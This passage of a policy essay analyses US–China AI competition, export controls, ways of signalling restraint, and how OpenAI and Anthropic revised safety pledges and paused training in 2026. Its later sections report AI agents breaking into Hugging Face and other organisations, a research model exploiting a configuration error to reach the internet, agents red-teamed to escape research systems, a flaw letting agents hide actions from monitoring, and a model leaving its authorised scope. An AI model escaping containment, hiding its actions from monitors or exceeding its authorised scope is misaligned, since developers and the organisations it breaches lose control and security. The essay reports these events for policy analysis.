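A faster race reduces the total risk of war only if it doesn't raise the annual risk too much. If a slow race lasts 20 years with a 2 percent chance of war each year, the overall chance is about 33 percent. A five-year race with the same annual risk lowers that to about 10 percent. But if racing faster raises the annual risk to 8 percent, the overall chance is about 34 percent, roughly the same as in the slow race.

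There is good reason to expect the annual risk to rise. In Powell's model, a shift in power that would be harmless if spread over five steps can cause a war if it happens in a single step. Brundage adds that competition is already leading companies to spend less time on testing, so a faster race would also bring more accidents. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the long, murky period that Kreps fears will not happen.

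Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. States could publish test results and the scale of their training runs without developing AI any faster.

### How AI projects differ from nuclear programmes

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for an attack on an AI project, but the targets differ in ways that matter.

| | Nuclear programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
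| What outsiders can see | Specialised plants, though a state may hide some | Large data centres, but not what they are computing |
| Civilian use | Fairly easy to separate from weapons work | Often the same chips and models |
| What survives an attack | Scientists, and any hidden material or equipment | Researchers, methods, copies of the model and other data centres |
| Who runs it | Usually the government | In the United States, private companies |
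| Can the target hit back? | It usually has no nuclear weapons yet | The United States and China already have them |

Some of these differences favour the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware from a fragile supply chain, and that most laboratories have poor security. An AI project today may therefore be easier to damage than Iran's enrichment halls under a mountain.

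Lasting damage would be harder to achieve. In 1981 Israel could achieve most of its aim by destroying one reactor. A developer whose data centre burns down can move to another if it has copies of its model, and its staff still know how they built it. Wildeford and Delaney expect such moves to become easier as companies learn to spread training over several sites. The attacker would also find it hard to hit only the dangerous project, since the same building may be serving hospitals and banks. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this mixing of civilian and military uses also makes AI much harder than nuclear technology to control by treaty.

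The last row of the table is the most important. States that attacked nuclear programmes in peacetime did so before the target had a bomb, and several governments still held back because the target could retaliate in other ways. An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would be an attack on a country that already has nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons probably discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but some sabotage would be too small or too ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. So if states act against each other's projects, spying and covert sabotage are much more likely than bombing.

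In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a conflict with the United States that was not about AI. This shows that a state at war will target data centres, but it is weak evidence that a state would start a war to destroy one.

### Export controls on chips

The MIRI essay asks why states have so far done little beyond export controls to stop each other's AI projects, if they have such strong reasons to do so. Leaders may not yet believe that superintelligence is close, or some states may have carried out covert sabotage. Export controls on chips are the clearest case so far of one state acting to hold back another's AI.

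In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences, which it would usually refuse, to sell the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It said China was using such technology to modernise its military and violate human rights. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said more broadly that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

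The United States has since both tightened and loosened the rules. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and in 2023 the US government banned those too. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked an even weaker chip, the H20, but within months it allowed sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider export applications for it case by case. Supporters of these sales argued that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to build its own, which is a different aim from keeping the largest possible lead.

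Chip controls should slow a rival if computing power matters as much as Hendrycks and colleagues believe. They report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its results on standard tests. If the leader's computing power doubles every year, a rival held to a quarter of that power is two years behind. But if the rival finds a method that needs only a quarter of the computation, it catches up, at least until the leader adopts the same method.

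DeepSeek's success is evidence both for and against the effectiveness of export controls. The company got impressive results from less hardware, which suggests that controls can't keep a skilled competitor far behind. But it reported using slower chips that Nvidia made for China, and that were legal when Nvidia sold them, for the model underlying R1. Its founder had also said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

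Smuggling weakens the controls further. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that sellers record every transfer of an advanced chip and that many more inspectors check where the chips are. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states. The case for that is easier to make, because a terrorist group can't build its own chip industry as China can.

China has put large sums into building its own chip industry. When Nvidia's H20 chip came back on sale in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They seem to have decided that relying on American chips was more dangerous than going without them, which suggests that US export controls had already changed China's long-term plans. China has also used its control of other materials to put pressure on the United States. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October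 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, then suspended many of them after a truce with Washington the following month.

The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 shows that cutting off a vital supply can provoke the war it is meant to prevent. China is less desperate under the chip export controls than Japan was as its oil ran down, because the chips China already owns keep working and its own factories are improving, so it becomes less dependent on imports over time. The controls may still raise the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, because the fewer of those chips China can buy, the less it would lose if a war stopped production.

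## How a state can make its restraint believable

Sabotage and export controls are meant to stop a rival from pulling ahead. A state that is already ahead faces the risk that frightened rivals may attack it. It could respond by convincing them that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage (a lasting, decisive lead). In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because even a war that the United States would probably win would be very damaging.

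They focus on the government, although American companies build the AI, because the government could buy the technology and rivals may see little difference between the government and the companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go, as a sign of American state power.

### A signalling game

In Patell and Guest's model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive. The leading state knows which it is, but its rival knows only the probability of each. First, the leading state chooses a costly signal. The rival sees it and decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

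Suppose a war costs each side 20 and being exploited costs the rival 100. An aggressive leading state would gain 60 by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained one would gain nothing by doing so. If the leading state holds back, both sides get 0. The rival should attack if it thinks exploitation is more than 20 percent likely. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leading state is aggressive, it will attack unless a signal lowers that estimate below 20 percent.

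Patell and Guest use four kinds of signal that the political scientist Kai Quek distinguished in 2021:

- **Tying hands** means accepting a penalty that the state pays only if it breaks its word. For example, it could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation.
- **A sunk cost** is one the state pays at once, whatever it does later, such as the expense of mobilising troops.
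- **An instalment cost** is one it pays later, again whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad.
- **A reducible cost** is one it pays at once but can recover by behaving well. It could leave assets with a third party that would return them only if it kept its promise.

The table shows what each signal does in the example, where a war would leave either kind of leading state with −20 or less.

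| Signal | Restrained state's payoff without war | Aggressive state's payoff without war | Should the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk or instalment cost of 10 | −10 | 50, by exploiting | Yes |
| Sunk or instalment cost of 30 | −30 | 30, by exploiting | Yes |
| Penalty or deposit of 40 | 0 | 20, by exploiting | Yes |
| Penalty or deposit of 70 | 0 | 0, by holding back | No |

A restrained state would give up 10 to avoid a war that would lose it 20. An aggressive state would make the same sacrifice and gain more from it, because avoiding war also gives it the chance to dominate. A rival that sees the sacrifice therefore still faces even odds that the state is aggressive. Raising the sacrifice to 30 doesn't help, because the restrained state would then prefer war, while the aggressive state would give up as much as 80 to avoid it.

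In an ordinary crisis, mobilising troops can show resolve because a state that cares more about the dispute has more reason to accept the burden of mobilising. But when the aim is to show restraint, an aggressive state has more reason than a restrained one to accept the burden of sending the signal.

A penalty of 70 works because even an aggressive state would be worse off if it exploited its advantage. Both types accept the penalty, so the rival still doesn't know which it faces, but it no longer needs to know because neither type would exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive state might refuse a heavy enough penalty if it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up. Refusing would reveal its intentions and also bring on the war.

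### When power or intentions change

The penalty has to outweigh what the state could gain once it is dominant, which may be far more than anything it can stake today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If advanced AI made exploitation worth 600 instead of 60, a penalty of 70 would no longer be enough.

The penalty for breaking a promise may also shrink as the state grows stronger. Other governments can punish the state only if they still have leverage over it, and voters may forgive a leader who made them richer by breaking a promise to a foreign rival. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial once AI has transformed the state's economy. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem that rising states face. Patell and Guest think a dominant state would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make a promise credible on its own.

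The second obstacle is the type shift problem. A new government may be more aggressive than the one that made the promise, or the same officials may change their minds as domination comes within reach. Suppose the rival is certain that today's government is sincere, but sees a 5 percent chance each year that it will turn aggressive and stay that way. The chance that it turns aggressive within five years is about 23 percent, enough to justify an attack in the example.

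Patell and Guest's appendix suggests that such changes could undermine even a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive state. That doesn't follow from their model, because a penalty that restrains a state that has always been aggressive should also restrain one that becomes aggressive later. The change matters if the new government expects to gain more from aggression than the penalty was designed to offset, or if the rival was relying only on the old government's good character. This is a fairly strong reason to prefer penalties to friendly gestures.

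Restraint is easier to demonstrate if the rival doubts that the danger is real. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the leading state would get it. The rival should then wait unless it thinks the leading state is more than 80 percent likely to exploit the advantage. The promise of restraint may not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

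### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, because each would be weak alone. The United States could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. It could also give senior military posts to people with a record of restraint, and let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-derived weapons.

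Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but the law would have to be worded to cover strikes using advanced AI. A 2014 war powers bill, which never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A strike using advanced AI might not involve troops or last that long. New rules could also backfire if rivals took them as evidence that the United States was about to acquire advanced AI weapons.

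### Taking the option away

If a state could make exploitation impossible, it would not need to convince anyone of its good intentions. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees". Most depend on technology that doesn't exist yet or doesn't work reliably enough.

| Measure | Intended effect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses to help attack other states | Removes the option | Reliable control over AI behaviour, and a way for rivals to check it |
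| Chips that block dangerous capabilities | Removes the option | The hardware, which may take several years to develop |
| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | Removes the option | Sensors and software that neither side can fool |
| Automatic shutdown of key assets after a first strike | Punishes a violation | Reliable detection of a first strike |
| AI chips kept in another country | Punishes a violation | Mainly political agreement |

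An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor that didn't refuse. Preventing that would mean keeping some behaviour unchanged across many generations of AI, which could make mistakes harder to correct.

Disabling a missile over certain territory is simpler to automate than deciding whether an enemy has attacked, because the missile only has to track its own location. Rivals would still want proof that nobody had removed the restriction or built other missiles without it.

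Keeping chips abroad depends least on new technology. The United States could keep using them remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Nobody would have to decide when to return this deposit, which matters because a state that got its deposit back could attack the next day. The United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival. The main difficulty is persuading any government to give up so much control, which Patell and Guest think is very unlikely today.

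### Inspections that help an attacker

Many of these measures require rivals to check what the leading state is doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but the same information may help an attacker.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state that thinks its rival is 20 percent likely to attack, and the state would lose 100 if an attack succeeded. If inspections raise an attack's chance of success from 30 to 50 percent, they add 4 to the state's expected loss, and it should accept them. But if inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would raise the chance to 90 percent, they would add 12 and the state should refuse them, so the two states may fail to reach an agreement even if both want one.

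Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is harder than nuclear technology to control by treaty, partly because of this trade-off. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Checking an advanced AI model might require access to its algorithms, its training data and plans for its use, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

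Monitoring computing power would reveal less, because inspectors could count chips without reading any code. But Patell and Guest note that rivals might have to track large numbers of chips across the United States to rule out secret data centres. An attacker could also use a complete register of data centres to choose targets. The extra danger may be small for the largest sites, which are hard to hide anyway, but it is greater for small sites that a state keeps in reserve in case of an attack.

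Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the standards. They cite the precedent of long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets still stood above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Separating military from civilian AI might help with limits on weapons, but it would do little to reassure a state that fears a civilian research model.

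### Protection as well as promises

In his chapter in the same collection, Karl Mueller includes reassurance, along with denial and punishment, among the ways to discourage a preventive attack. Reassurance makes peace more attractive to the rival. He argues that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the rival behaves well.

These approaches can conflict. A state can't protect its data centres as well as possible and also leave them exposed as a guarantee of good behaviour. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it better at attacking, and forces strong enough to punish an attack can look like preparations for one. Mueller therefore favours measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better ways of identifying who carried out a cyberattack. Spare capacity is expensive, though, and the private companies that own most of the American AI industry may not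 want to pay for it.

The Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller relies mostly on denial. It borrows from the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and aims to let the United States avoid disaster whoever is ahead in AI. Its great advantage is that neither side has to believe the other's promises. But it does less to reassure a rival that fears American domination, and by making the United States harder to hurt, it also makes the country harder to punish for breaking its word.

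In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr calls for the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. He also wants the United States to gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all make its society and AI industry more resilient.

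Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough lets one state dominate the other. If he is right, states would be less tempted to break a promise at each step, and modest penalties might be enough to deter them. If progress is sudden, the promises would be weakest when they mattered most, and the plan would depend on resilience. His call for the fullest knowledge of Chinese AI programmes also faces Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since China couldn't be sure that the United States wanted the information only for reassurance.

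### The American–Chinese dialogue of 2026

Mazarr and Mueller recommend cooperation between the United States and China on shared AI risks. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the talks. President Trump dislikes the word "artificial", so the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

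The quoted terms don't limit AI development or protect either country's projects from attack. Agreeing to them is cheap talk by Patell and Guest's standards, because an aggressive government could do so as easily as a restrained one.

The channel could still help prevent a war that neither side wants. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If something similar happened to a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. A quick warning could correct the mistake, but only if Beijing believed it, since a real attacker might also claim it was an accident.

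The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support, partly because China still believes it can catch up.

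US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said the work had begun, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But he said the two governments were still setting up the incident channel, more than six weeks after agreeing to it. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. They could probably share general methods fairly safely, but detailed results might show a rival what a model can do and where it is weak.

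## How AI developers have acted towards their rivals

The United States and China can share test results only if the companies that build the models cooperate. Those companies have published rules about when to hold back, and some of the rules depend on what competitors do.

### Promises that depend on a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, and said it would count its mission as fulfilled if it helped someone else succeed. A company that felt this way would have very low enmity in the race model by Armstrong and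 colleagues.

OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival that shares its values and is close to building AGI first, but this promise is hard to apply. Suppose OpenAI gives itself a 70 percent chance of building AGI within two years and gives such a rival 60 percent. The rival meets the charter's suggested threshold of a better-than-even chance within two years, but OpenAI could still say that the rival isn't going to get there first. OpenAI would also judge whether the rival was careful and shared its values, and a company that has spent heavily on its own project has an obvious reason to decide that nobody else qualifies. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, so it would have to compete hard until the promise took effect.

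OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this promise as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit it, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody held the ring. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company seems to have stopped relying on the promise without formally withdrawing it.

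OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with a careless rival instead of a careful one. It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this, it may adjust its own safeguards in the same area, but only if it

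- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show this.

When OpenAI published the framework, critics objected to a sentence saying that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* follows that sentence with much the same conditions as the full document. The conditions matter because if two developers had this rule, neither could undercut the other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other.

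A developer without the rule could still lead others to weaken their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a rival released a similar system with safeguards at 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still meet the third condition. The first condition is meant to prevent this, but it applies to one developer's decision at a time. If ten developers each added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, and each called its share negligible, the total increase would still be about ten points. The rule does require OpenAI to announce any such change, so outsiders could see it.

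### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, applied regardless of what rivals did. Its safety levels required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models' abilities outgrew the company's safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

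The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced an earlier pledge with three that depend on what competitors do. The company argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In the new pledges, "highly capable" roughly describes a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

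| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
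| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises commit Anthropic to the least in a close race, where most of the models predict the greatest danger. If Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them is careless, the first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second doesn't apply because of the careless rival. The third promise might lead Anthropic to copy a safety measure but wouldn't make it wait.

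In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and by July it said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. That statement gives some indication of Anthropic's intent, but a rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely on it.

Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a good argument against the old rule. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A company shouldn't be the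 only judge of such a question when one answer would force it to stop work.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy from inside Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise its commitments. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop important ones if other developers didn't adopt anything similar. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for many people thinking it was binding itself to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises.

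Anthropic's old pledge to pause was a weaker commitment than it looked, because its board can change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and the main penalty is damage to Anthropic's reputation. Rivals now have less reason to believe such a promise from any developer, even a sincere one.

### Pauses after accidents and tests

The pauses of 2026 had little to do with these clauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned runs were still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August.

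Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason for the pause. Early evidence suggested that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of any such model until it had worked out suitable safeguards. OpenAI was therefore partly following its own rule, though the pause was less strict than a complete halt.

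OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It approved its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented competitors as a reason to hurry. He spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to improve safety and to prepare for similar developments outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

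A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents found, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed training on 1 October.

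OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume frontier AI training. Three weeks later, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

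In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December, however, OpenAI was selling another new model, Sol 6.2.

Anthropic also held back after its own accidents. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. A month later it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

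These cases are fairly good evidence that developers will stop some work when their own systems get out of control, but much weaker evidence that they would stop for long while a rival caught up. OpenAI's two main pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first was only partial. Even if all its work had stopped, a competitor six months behind would have closed only about a seventh of the gap. Some of the harm from a hacking accident also falls on the company responsible, which loses customers' trust and may face legal action, so self-interest explains these pauses better than it would explain a long halt to reduce a danger everyone shares.

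### Pledges to match each other

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more ambitious proposal on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's position, writing that "Dario is right", but his statement did not commit him to anything.

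This is the clearest case of one developer responding to another's restraint. Anthropic made a visible first move that required a modest sacrifice, and its closest competitor promised to do the same. But the step they both accepted doesn't slow either of them down. Evaluators would help mainly by letting each company check whether the other was keeping to a later agreement on pace. The METR and Redwood review shows that outsiders can find problems a company has missed.

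On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need the proposed common slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that a company would knowingly take risks because its competitors were taking them.

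Two weeks later Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Meta could sign without Zuckerberg changing his mind. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He also vowed never to "stifle" AI, so the companies had little reason to expect the government to slow down a rival that refused to slow down voluntarily.

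### Whether rivals sped up or slowed down

Anthropic's argument for dropping its old pledge would be stronger if competitors had rushed ahead whenever one developer paused, and weaker if they had paused too. So far there is no clear sign of either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. Neither company postponed its announcement, but both must have been preparing these models since well before the pause, so the dates don't show that they hurried. OpenAI also seems not to have made the pause public until about 25 September, too late for Anthropic's release to have been a response to the news.

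The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic during the summer came close together, and each company gave its own incidents as the reason. Similar accidents with similar technology are a simpler explanation for the timing than reciprocal restraint.

Rivals can respond to a pause only if they know about it. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't say so until 23 October. For three weeks its competitors may have thought it was still paused, and they could have used that time to slow down safely or to try to catch up. There is no public record of which they chose. A pause would do little to reassure anyone unless developers announced when it started and ended and let someone confirm it.

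Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pauses. Astra might have come out in August, or ordinary technical problems might have delayed it until September anyway. Researchers could estimate the effect if they had many similar projects to compare, but there have been only a handful of pauses, at two companies, over about three months.

The public reasons for stopping also come mostly from the companies themselves, and a company looks better if it cites safety than if it admits the product didn't work well enough to sell. OpenAI's reports of its own accidents are more believable than most corporate statements because they were embarrassing and outside groups examined some of them. But a developer that shortened its testing because a competitor was about to launch would be unlikely to announce it. The public record therefore probably makes developers look more restrained than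 they are.

### Cutting off a competitor's tool

Companies can also act against a rival's capabilities by refusing to sell to it. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers. SpaceX already owned Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, so OpenAI was now supplying models to a direct competitor's product. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI said it would end the contract on 12 November and provide no new models before then.

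In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk had acknowledged that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI also said it had a new responsibility to make sure that customers used Astra properly. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, said "It boils down to trust," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

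OpenAI's stated reason is itself partly competitive, because a company that stops a rival from distilling its models is protecting its lead as well as its contract. OpenAI may also have wanted to weaken a rival, or the long feud between Altman and Musk may have decided the matter, but neither motive is documented.

OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor was a weak way to hold SpaceX back. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of the tool's traffic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts for some features or install OpenAI's separate coding extension. Anthropic said it would keep adding computing power for its Claude models in Cursor. Government export controls can bind every supplier in a country, but a single company that cuts off a customer may send it to a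 competitor.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the November deadline arrived instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The deal keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, gives more developers and businesses access to Astra, and includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

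OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats what the technology site TechCrunch labelled as guesses. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have hoped that OpenAI would rent space in its data centres, as Anthropic reportedly does for $1.25 billion a month. The threat to leave may also have helped OpenAI win better terms, but that doesn't show OpenAI was bluffing in August. Neither company has published the new protections, so outsiders can't tell whether they would stop SpaceX from training its own models on OpenAI's output.
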